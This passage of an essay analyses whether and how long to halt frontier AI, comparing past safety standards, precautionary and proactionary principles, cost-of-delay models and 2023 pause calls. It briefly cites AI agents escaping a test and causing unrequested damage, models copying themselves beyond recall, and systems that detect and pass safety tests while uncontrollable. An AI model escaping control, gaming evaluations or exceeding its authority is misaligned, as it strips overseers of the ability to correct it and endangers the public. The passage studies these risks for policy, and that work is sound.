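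So far, researchers have held back from building mirror life rather than relax the safety standard. Kate Adamala, one of the 38 scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria, stopped her own work towards a mirror cell. Scientists discussed further restrictions at Asilomar in February 2025 and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. Some doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to spread. Others accept the warning but disagree about where research should stop, for example whether anyone should build a mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins.

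The standard for mirror bacteria has been easy to keep, because researchers gave up a project that was still far off and kept most of its likely benefits. It would be harder to keep if several laboratories were close to making a mirror bacterium and a company expected to profit from one.

### What made standards give way

Recombinant DNA is the only one of these cases in which people relaxed the standard mainly because the risk proved smaller than feared. Even there, they allowed most of the work to resume before they had that evidence, because they trusted the containment measures. Saccharin also turned out to be less dangerous than it seemed, but Congress had protected it long before anyone knew that.

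Cost mattered more for pesticides, and it is the main reason California is reconsidering nuclear power. The state's 1976 standard has survived for fifty years because California could get electricity in other ways. The zero-risk rule for pesticides lasted 38 years, but for much of that time the EPA did not enforce it strictly. Congress replaced the rule four years after a court required the EPA to enforce it. People may tolerate an unreachable standard for a long time if it has exceptions or there are good substitutes for what it forbids.

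Gain-of-function research resumed mainly because officials had a procedure for approving some projects and rejecting others, though the expected benefits also influenced the decision. A halt on AI development until there is an adequate safety policy could end the same way, because a government can adopt a policy without anyone having made the technology safer.

The recombinant DNA case is the most encouraging for people who want to pause AI development and then resume it. But biologists could safely study a weakened organism, and what they learned applied to the experiments they wanted to do. AI researchers can study weaker models, but dangerous behaviour may appear only in stronger ones.

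A halt was also easier to organise in most of these cases. In 1974 only a small number of laboratories could do the relevant experiments, and most depended on public money. The US government could pause much of the world's gain-of-function research by withholding grants. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they have private funding and compete across borders. Inspectors can find a nuclear plant or measure pesticide residue, but a company can train a model in an ordinary-looking data centre and copy it in minutes.

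Commercial pressure was weak for recombinant DNA in 1974, when the biotechnology industry barely existed, and it remains weak for mirror life. It was stronger for nuclear power and pesticides, and California's ban shows that a standard can survive opposition from large companies. But those companies had other ways to make money, while stopping frontier development would threaten the main business of OpenAI or Anthropic.

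Five well-known cases cannot show how often such standards succeed, because people remember halts that caused a public argument and may never hear of a project that a company quietly abandoned as too dangerous. The cases also differ from AI in how much could be lost. Pesticides in food could cause many cancers but not end civilisation, so the decision to accept a small risk from them is weak evidence about what risk to accept from AI. Gain-of-function research and mirror life are closer to AI in possible harm, but researchers resumed gain-of-function work while experts still disagreed about the danger, and nobody yet knows how to build mirror life.

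## Precautionary and proactionary principles

Precautionary and proactionary principles are general rules for making decisions when the size of a risk is unknown. Officials faced such a decision when they restarted gain-of-function research while experts still disagreed about the danger, and so did biologists when they gave up work on mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. Three questions help compare the principles: what kind of threat triggers each rule, who bears the burden of proof, and what action it then calls for.

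### The weak and the strong precautionary principle

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective precautions. The principle doesn't mention the burden of proof or require any particular precaution. It rules out only scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, so someone who thinks a precaution costs too much can still oppose it.

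The standard example of a strong version is the 1998 Wingspread statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN). Like Principle 15, it does not require scientific certainty before precautions are taken, but it applies to any threat of harm to human health or the environment, serious or not, and has no condition about cost. Whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof. The decision must be made openly and democratically, after considering every alternative, including doing nothing. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) is stricter because it requires the proponent to prove an activity's "harmlessness".

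Sunstein regards the weak versions as sensible but, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, also trivial, because everybody already follows them. That seems doubtful in the case of AI. Anyone who argues that governments should leave AI alone until the evidence of catastrophic risk is conclusive is using uncertainty as a reason to delay, which Principle 15 rules out.

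### Sunstein's objection and his narrower rule

A worse problem with the strong version is that it "leads in no direction at all", as Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so the principle forbids them all. Suppose a government blocks an AI model that would have found a cancer drug. Some patients will die who would have lived, and nobody can prove that the ban is harmless. The Wingspread rule would then forbid both the model and the ban.

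The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe dangers. This reply defends Principle 15 but not the Wingspread statement, which does not require the danger to be severe. A defender of Wingspread could say that supporters of a ban have nothing to prove because a ban is not an "activity". But that assumes that harm from stopping people counts for less than harm from letting them go ahead, which a patient waiting for the drug might dispute.

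A better repair is to narrow what triggers the principle. The philosopher Daniel Steel requires that a precautionary principle never recommend against its own precautions. If only a realistic chance of human extinction triggered the principle, an uncontrollable model might qualify, but a few years without that model probably would not. The principle would then give an answer, though it would no longer help with smaller harms.

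Sunstein similarly narrows the precautionary principle to irreversible and catastrophic harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Where a catastrophe is possible, he would have them take special precautions against the worst case. He gives three grounds for the latter in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay precautions that must be paid for now but bring benefits much later. And risk, where people know the probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they don't. The first two grounds concern mistakes in weighing costs and benefits, so they are reasons to correct those mistakes but not to ignore what a precaution costs.

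### Who has to prove what

If nobody can prove that a model is safe and nobody can prove that it is dangerous, whoever bears the burden of proof loses the argument. So when no one can meet the safety standard, the choice of who bears that burden nearly decides whether developers may build the system.

Proposals to put the burden of proof on developers usually require them to show to some threshold that an activity is safe, instead of requiring opponents to show to some threshold that it is harmful. Critics often assume that developers must therefore prove safety with absolute certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception, though the Sierra Club's wording shows where people might get it. How high to set the threshold is a separate question, so a developer could bear the whole burden and still face a threshold as low as Yudkowsky's 50%.

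One argument for placing the burden on developers is that they have the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the precautionary principle to AI in international law, takes this argument from Judge Weeramantry's 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand tried to continue its case against French nuclear tests. Weeramantry pointed out that the party causing a threat may hold most of the knowledge about it. The paper argues that AI developers should likewise fully understand the threat from their products before selling them.

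Developers know more than outsiders about how they trained and tested a model. But if Pachocki is right that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, even developers may not understand the threat. Weeramantry's argument is a good reason to make developers investigate and disclose what they find, but not to rule against them if the investigation is inconclusive.

One argument for precaution compares the harm done by different kinds of error. Scientists normally take most care to avoid false positives, such as announcing that a chemical causes cancer when it does not. Some philosophers think regulators should worry more about false negatives, because declaring a dangerous chemical safe can be disastrous. If wrongly trusting an AI model could kill everyone, while wrongly distrusting it would delay its benefits, inconclusive evidence should count against the developer.

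Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people find out. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to gather evidence, while a company that may sell until someone proves harm might prefer not to look. She also discusses sharing the burden, so that opponents would have to offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm and proponents would have to supply information before getting approval.

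*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes instead that governments decide how severe an impact is and how much risk to accept, and that frontier developers be required to demonstrate safety cases. It suggests that developers might then compete to produce better safety cases, but also that these duties are fairly likely to keep falling on deployers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model. A deployer can test how a model behaves in its own product, but it is badly placed to show that the model won't escape control elsewhere.

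The precautionary principle also has a weaker legal reading, on which it permits restrictions without requiring them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* suggests that this reading could help protect a state whose AI rules lead to claims under international economic law. Under this reading, a government could halt a model without proof of harm, but it could also let the model go ahead.

### Reasoning by the worst case

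The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to make precaution precise with a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor rule for most decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore borrows conditions from John Rawls and would use maximin only if all of them hold:

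1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable worst outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Advanced AI seems to meet the condition about probabilities. Published estimates of the probability of doom vary widely, Altman does not know how anyone could make one, and Narayanan and Kapoor think no meaningful estimate is possible. Someone who trusts a particular estimate might still give extra weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from a general aversion to bad outcomes, which can apply even when the probabilities are precise. That aversion supports caution, but not necessarily maximin, which is based only on the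 worst case.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome. In an essay for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, the sociologist Steve Fuller considers a disaster much more likely to kill "a substantial portion of humanity" than everyone, but few people would find that acceptable either. The cautious option may not avoid extinction, however. If one company abstains and a rival builds the same system, the worst outcome is still extinction, so maximin gives the company no reason to abstain. A halt that covered every developer would have a better worst case if governments could enforce it.

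Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to accept that a threat must be a realistic possibility for the principle to apply. The threat need not be probable. The bioethicist David Resnik would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and precedent. The attack on Hugging Face is a precedent for AI agents leaving a test and doing serious damage that nobody asked for, but the plausibility of permanent loss of control still rests on argument rather than precedent.

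People disagree most about the gains. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a January 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and several transhumanists, including the philosopher Max More. More said that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help prevent it. If he is right, decision-makers should care a great deal about the gains they would give up by halting. The minimum that a halt guarantees also looks worse, because people alive today would have only their ordinary lifespans.

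Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI answer in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that "now or never" is a false dichotomy, because humanity could take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits later. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration and seem to expect a very long delay before anyone builds superintelligence. The benefits might then reach later generations, but they would come too late for most people now alive. Gardiner's condition about gains is therefore easier to accept for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future than for someone who mainly wants to help the living.

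The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This helps the cautious side, because a supporter of a halt could admit that cures for cancer and ageing would be enormously valuable and claim only that they could not compensate for extinction. That claim would be implausible if people knew that the risk was minute, but Gardiner's rule applies only when they do not know the probability.

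Another rule, minimax regret, counts forgone gains directly. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome people could have had in hindsight, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose that ordinary life scores 0, a medical breakthrough scores 10 and extinction scores −1,000. If people wait and the model would have been controllable, their regret is 10. If they build and the model is uncontrollable, their regret is 1,000, so they should wait, as maximin also recommends. Minimax regret would favour building only if the benefits were larger than the loss from extinction. Someone might believe this if they expected AI to give every living person centuries of extra life and gave no weight to future generations.

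*There is no core to precaution* objects to reducing precaution to one decision rule. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. AI developers have comparable practices, such as isolating a model during tests and limiting who can use it. These are useful when people have some control over a model, but someone must still decide whether to build a model that people might not control at all.

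### More's proactionary principle

Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a replacement for the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that he chaired. *The Proactionary Principle* (July 2005) breaks it into ten rules. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. Decision-makers should consider restricting an activity only if its potential impact has "both significant probability and severity". They must keep any restriction proportionate to the probable effects and revisit it once conditions may have changed.

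The principle also requires people to count the harm from restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct effects. More accuses supporters of precaution of assuming that regulation never harms anyone's health. He argues that it can hold back an economy, lower living standards and so make people less healthy. For example, he says campaigners opposed pesticides because traces might cause cancer, without considering whether restricting pesticides would increase cancer rates. Econlib (2007) describes the principle as an application of opportunity cost, in which progress that people never see because someone prevented it is as real a loss as visible damage.

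This criticism works better against Wingspread than against Rio. A government cannot tell whether a precaution is cost-effective without counting its costs, so Principle 15 already requires some of the accounting More wants. More quotes the cost-effectiveness clause but still considers every version of the principle biased against progress.

In November 2005, More circulated a revision with a new rule that decision-makers should let people make their own trade-offs whenever feasible. A patient can decide whether to try an experimental drug because the patient bears most of the risk, but nobody can make a private decision about a risk of extinction, since one developer's choice exposes everyone else.

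Fuller and Veronika Lipińska developed More's idea in their book *The Proactionary Imperative*. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller describes the principle as the view that it is better to embrace risk as an opportunity than to fear it. *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (Fuller 2014) presents a political programme that the book also pursues. An essay by Fuller, excerpted in *Proactionaries vs. Precautionaries* (2021), describes the aim as remaking the welfare state to encourage "securitized risk taking". More relies mainly on courts and insurers to deal with the damage from new technology, whereas Fuller gives the state a larger role in supporting people who take risks. Both approaches assume that institutions able to provide the money will survive the damage.

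### Risks that nobody can learn from

More recommends "learning by acting" and prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. Neither is possible if the first serious failure kills everybody. His July 2005 text makes no explicit exception for such a risk. He gives irreversible impacts priority over transient ones, but he also puts immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and proven threats before "hypothetical" ones. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but nobody has proved that it will happen, and More does not explain which consideration should prevail.

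Another of More's rules could support restriction. If a risky activity also has benefits, decision-makers should discount its harms more when people could more feasibly adapt to them. Nobody could adapt to extinction, so that harm would not be discounted at all. If critics could show a significant probability of extinction, More's demand for proportionate measures would seem to justify very severe ones, possibly including a halt. This result would not require an exception to his principle, but critics would have to find the evidence without running the trial that would supply it.

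The futurist David Wood put the objection to More directly in *The rise of AI* (Wood 2023), arguing that people can let local failures happen and learn from them, but must take a different approach to a failure that would bring global "ruin". More replied in a comment that his principle covers all AI risks, including doom, and that it starts from a presumption in favour of innovation but does not rule out precautions. He would use liability, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central AI agency because he expected it to overregulate, as he thinks the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has, or to fall under the influence of the companies it regulates. In a 2006 article, More had also suggested industry standards, self-regulation and transparency, and warned that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone.

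More's reply confirms that he has no separate rule for ruin. A product recall could in principle come before the worst harm, but a company might be unable to recall a model that had copied itself to other people's computers. His allies in the 2026 debate instead proposed the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. Unlike a recall, this approach aims to prevent the first failure, but it works only if no single situation defeats every safeguard.

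Wood and More also disagreed about how to estimate the chance of disaster, which matters because More's principle requires that chance to be significant. More's essay on AI risk had quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, among them that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If all eight must hold, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. Wood answered that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, so the probabilities add up. With 20 independent routes to disaster, each with a 0.4% chance, the total would be about 7.5%. These percentages are only illustrative, but with such different estimates the same caution could look excessive to More and moderate to Wood. More conceded that adding makes sense for AI risks in general. He still thought his approach mostly suited the specific doom scenario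 he had discussed, and said his essay had ended up listing obstacles to disaster without multiplying probabilities.

### A model that would speed up medical research

Suppose a developer wants to build a general-purpose model that would probably bring several new drugs to patients years earlier. Neither the developer nor its critics can show whether people could keep the model under control. The table applies each rule to this case, extending the Rio rule from the environment to human safety.

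| Rule | Verdict on the model | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Take cost-effective precautions now, which may or may not include a ban | Evidence about what a ban would cost and prevent |
| Wingspread | Do not build, unless the ban also counts as a threat to health | The developer shows that the model is controllable |
| Sunstein's rule for catastrophes | Take special precautions against loss of control | Evidence that loss of control could not be catastrophic |
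| Gardiner's maximin | Do not build, if all four conditions hold | A reliable estimate of the risk, or gains too important to forgo |
| More's proactionary principle | Build, and hold the developer liable for harm | Critics show a significant probability of severe harm |

The Wingspread statement and More's principle lead to opposite verdicts because neither side can prove its case, so better evidence would bring them closer together. If research established a 10% chance that people would permanently lose control of the model, critics would have met More's burden of proof, and he would have to consider severe restrictions. If defenders repeatedly found and stopped more capable agents on an isolated network, the developer would be more likely to meet Wingspread's burden. The main factual disagreement is therefore about how likely people are to lose control permanently.

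They might also disagree about whether the drugs depend on this particular model. If a narrower system, trained only for biology and unable to break into computers, could find most of the same drugs, patients would lose much less from a ban on the general model. More tells decision-makers to consider "other credible options", and Wingspread requires them to examine the alternatives, so a supporter of either principle should ask how the narrower system compares before accepting or rejecting the general model.

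If the evidence remains inconclusive, people still have to decide who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. Consent doesn't settle the matter, because building the system would expose billions of people to a danger they never agreed to, but patients who die waiting for a drug didn't agree to the delay either. The stronger reason to put the burden on the developer is that nobody could undo a permanent loss of control, whereas a government can lift a mistaken ban, although too late for some patients.

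## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk

Patients who die while the world waits for a safer model are part of the cost of delay. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how much safety the delay buys. Delay is worthwhile if:

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > benefit forgone by waiting

### The break-even point for people now alive

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, generously, that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then mean 60 million deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean 8 billion. Since 60 million is 0.75% of 8 billion, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. People should therefore wait if a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, saving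 80 million expected lives, but not if it would cut the risk only to 9.5%, saving 40 million.

The true break-even point is probably lower. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects even systems close to AGI to reduce death rates slowly at first, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to spread around the world. If AI prevented one death in ten during the year, a risk reduction of 0.075 points would justify the delay. People who die of ordinary causes are also older than average, so unless AI would give them very long lives, each loses fewer years than a typical victim of extinction. But counting benefits the calculation leaves out, such as higher incomes, would raise the break-even point.

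The answer also differs from person to person. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries at 0.05% to 0.08%. Someone that age who cared only about surviving should accept a year's delay if it reduced the risk from AI by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A patient with a 50% chance of dying within the year would need a reduction of nearly 50 percentage points. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many of the old and sick, therefore favours an earlier launch.

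### If the bar is out of reach for good

Suppose building the system carries a 10% risk of extinction that no research can ever lower. A five-year delay would cause up to 300 million deaths and leave the risk at 10%. Waiting and then building is therefore worse than building now, which leaves a choice between building now and never building.

Bostrom makes this comparison for people now alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, their life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

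That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If it added two years, the limit would be just under 5%. Even with the 1,400 years, someone who values each year of life 3% less than the year before should accept a risk of no more than about 44%.

Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the last, with the 3% discount and a life twice as good after superintelligence. If safety never improves, launching is still the best choice at a 50% risk, but not at 80%.

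In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are narrower than this reading suggests. The paper takes a viewpoint that counts only existing people, and in the online discussion of it, Bostrom told another critic that he would not defend that viewpoint as the correct one.

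In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones gets much lower limits when AI brings wealth but not longer lives. He starts from the estimate that an average American values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption. He then supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. How long they should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion.

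If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, they should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use it at all. If the coefficient is 2, no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing above a certain limit. Even at a yearly risk of 1%, people should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

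His second model calculates the largest single, immediate risk of extinction that people should accept in return for AI, so it doesn't need an estimate of the actual risk. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Infinite consumption, starting at once, would raise the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth would be 29%. Longer life raises the limit much more than wealth does because the ceiling does not apply to it.

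| Benefit if AI succeeds | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% |
| Bostrom: the same, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| Bostrom: 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate, risk aversion 2 | 29% |
| Jones: 10% growth only, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones: 10% growth only, risk aversion 3 | 1.9% |

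Even the lowest of these limits is about 15 million times the worked example's limit of 1.25 in a billion, which applied to each year and ignored the benefits of AI. Someone who accepts Jones's or Bostrom's method therefore has a reason to reject a limit that strict, but could still accept a looser one. For example, Altman's refusal to take even a 6% risk is consistent with Jones's results if AI mainly makes people richer, but not if it also doubles their lifespans.

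Jones, like the worked example, gives no extra weight to a disaster that kills everyone at once, but he notes that doing so could justify lower limits. When he gives future generations more weight, the limit for infinite consumption with a coefficient of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from about 30% to 91%, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

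### If the bar is only out of reach now

If safety research can lower the risk, a third option is to build the system later. Jones says that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and that limits like his apply once it cannot.

Suppose the risk starts at 10% and research halves it each year. The first year of delay lowers it by 5 points, the second by 2.5 and the third by 1.25, all above the break-even figure of 0.75. The fourth year would lower it by only 0.625 points, so people should wait three years and then build. The delay would lose 180 million lives and save an expected 700 million. If research instead removed only 5% of the remaining risk each year, the first year would lower it by half a point, too little to justify waiting. With a 10% starting risk, research has to remove at least 7.5% of the risk a year to justify any delay.

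After three years of halving, the remaining risk is 1.25%, or 100 million expected deaths. Under the break-even rule, people would build at this point, although the system would still miss the worked example's bar by a factor of 10 million. Reaching that bar at the same pace would take about 27 years, during which 1.6 billion people would die whom the system could have saved. So the case for delay doesn't necessarily justify waiting until the system meets a very strict standard. But this result depends on the generous assumption about benefits. If AI prevented only one death in a hundred, people should wait ten years, by which time the risk would be about 0.01%.

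Bostrom's model of timing produces a similar pattern. If the starting risk is 20% and research removes 1% of it a year, people should launch at once. If research removes 10% a year, they should wait about eight months, and if it removes 50% a year, they should wait 2.6 years. Very fast progress shortens the wait again because the work is soon done. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of it a year, they should wait 9.4 years.

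These waits would be longer if the model used the actual death rate. Bostrom assumes that people face the same chance of dying every year, so to give them an average of 40 more years he sets it at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The real figure is about 0.75%, because deaths are concentrated in old age and most people alive are not old. In his eight-month case, the first year of research lowers the risk by 2 points, and at his death rate, deaths during that year offset almost exactly that much. At the real rate, they offset about 0.6 points. With 0.75% in his formula, the best wait grows from eight months to about eleven years, or a little less because the death rate of the people waiting rises as they age.

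Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years and research then removes risk at 70% a year for about four months and at 25% a year for the following year, before slowing down. If the risk would be 20% without this research, the best pause is about nine months. This advice assumes that people can study the system safely before they launch it. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a test, which makes this assumption doubtful for a much more capable system.

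Counting future generations can justify a far longer wait. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives possible, while extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts every possible future person should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

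This reasoning doesn't support waiting if the risk can never fall. It might not support giving up superintelligence permanently either. If humanity could not settle other stars without superintelligence, never building it would forfeit nearly all the lives in Bostrom's estimate. A utilitarian of this kind might then accept a large risk, but one who thought humanity could settle other stars by safer means would not.

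The risk of extinction from other causes also limits how long such a utilitarian should wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk of launching with the risks humanity runs while waiting, assuming a successful launch would end them. It is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the yearly risk from everything else. If that yearly risk were 0.1%, a programme whose launch risk started at 10% and halved each year should continue for six years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. He also warns that selfish developers might rationally gamble more than humanity should, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk.

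### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the system safer, because people may learn whether the system is dangerous. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained that when one choice is irreversible and the other is not, the reversible choice has an extra value, called option value, because people can still change their minds after learning more.

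Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI system is uncontrollable. A controllable system is worth 100 if built now and 90 if built next year. An uncontrollable one is worth −1,000, and never building the system is worth 0. Nobody can undo the decision to build.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Build now | 45 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then build | 35.5 |
| Wait a year, learn whether the system is controllable, then decide | 85.5 |

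Building now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which beats never building, so someone who compared only those two options would go ahead. But waiting and learning is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, because people get 90 in the 95% of cases where the system is controllable and avoid the disaster in the rest. If the test never raised a false alarm, it would need to catch only 19% of uncontrollable systems for waiting to beat building now. If an uncontrollable system recognised the test and always passed, waiting would be worth only 35.5, less than building now.

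In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this idea to a technology that spreads through many industries. In their model, the technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it will be unable to give it up. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe. For example, if there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would arrive after ten years on average, ten years without one reduce the chance to about 8%, and twenty years to about 3%. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first, in the industries where it could do least harm, and to speed up later. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly if they don't bear all the losses from a disaster.

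A faster-growing technology can deserve slower adoption, because the harm grows along with the technology's capabilities. Suppose the new technology produces 20% more than the old one, the damage after a disaster is twice the new technology's output, and half the industries could not switch back. Suppose also that the old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 5%. With the probabilities above, the expected yearly loss from adopting is about 93% of the old technology's output if the new one grows at 3% a year, and about 153% if it grows at 4%. The immediate gain is 20% either way, so people should wait at both growth rates, but the argument for waiting is stronger at the faster one. These numbers are illustrative, not Acemoglu and Lensman's estimates.

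Their model fits a recoverable disaster better than extinction, since society survives and some industries can return to the old technology. They also assume, for simplicity, that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries have adopted the new technology. That may not hold for AI if, as Pachocki says, progress on alignment is intertwined with progress in AI, because a halt would then stop some of the learning that makes waiting valuable.

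Waiting can also close options. Bostrom writes that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or that development might move to less scrupulous countries or secret projects. He adds that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly once it ended. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, points out that governments can act too early and lock in bad rules, or too late to govern the technology meaningfully.

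The two-period example can include these dangers. Suppose that waiting would reveal whether the system was controllable, but might also lead to a permanent ban, which is worth 0. Waiting is still better than building now if the chance of a ban is below 47%. Suppose instead that a careless rival might build first, and that its system would have a 20% chance of being uncontrollable. Waiting is then better only if the chance of the rival building first is below 19%. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even with a moderate chance of losing the option to build safely, but not with a high one.

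For a single developer, the break-even rule must also account for what others will do. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of a developer's system from 10% to 8%, but there is an 80% chance that a rival will immediately build an equally risky system instead, and that whoever builds first is the only one to build. The delay then lowers the total risk by only 0.4 percentage points instead of 2. It also sacrifices less, because the rival's system would bring the same benefits, so the break-even reduction falls from 0.75 points to 0.15 and the delay is still worthwhile. But if the risk from the rival's system exceeds about 10.3%, the developer does more good by building now.

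## Calls to halt frontier AI because alignment is unsolved

A halt that bound every developer would remove the rival from this calculation. Campaigners and researchers have called for one since March 2023, mostly arguing that nobody should build much more powerful AI before somebody knows how to align it. They disagree about what should stop and for how long, and some of their reasons are unrelated to alignment.

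### Two calls from March 2023

The best-known call is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue.

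The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, eventually replace humanity or take control of civilisation, and it objects to leaving these decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Solving alignment would help with only some of these worries. An aligned system would still write propaganda for someone who wanted it, and it might replace workers more reliably than a misaligned one.

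The letter also contains an argument against building. Its signatories say that developers should build powerful systems only when they are confident that the risks are manageable, and that this confidence should increase with the size of a system's potential effects. They add that nobody, not even their developers, can reliably control the newest systems. Together these claims support stopping until developers can justify such confidence, which might take much longer than six months.

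Yudkowsky refused to sign for roughly this reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (TIME, 29 March 2023), he pointed out that it had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, even if "safe" meant only not killing literally everyone. His whole case is that alignment is unsolved, and Futurism quotes him as saying that surviving superhuman AI would take new scientific insights and probably a different kind of AI.

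Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the limit as training methods improved. They would also be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war.

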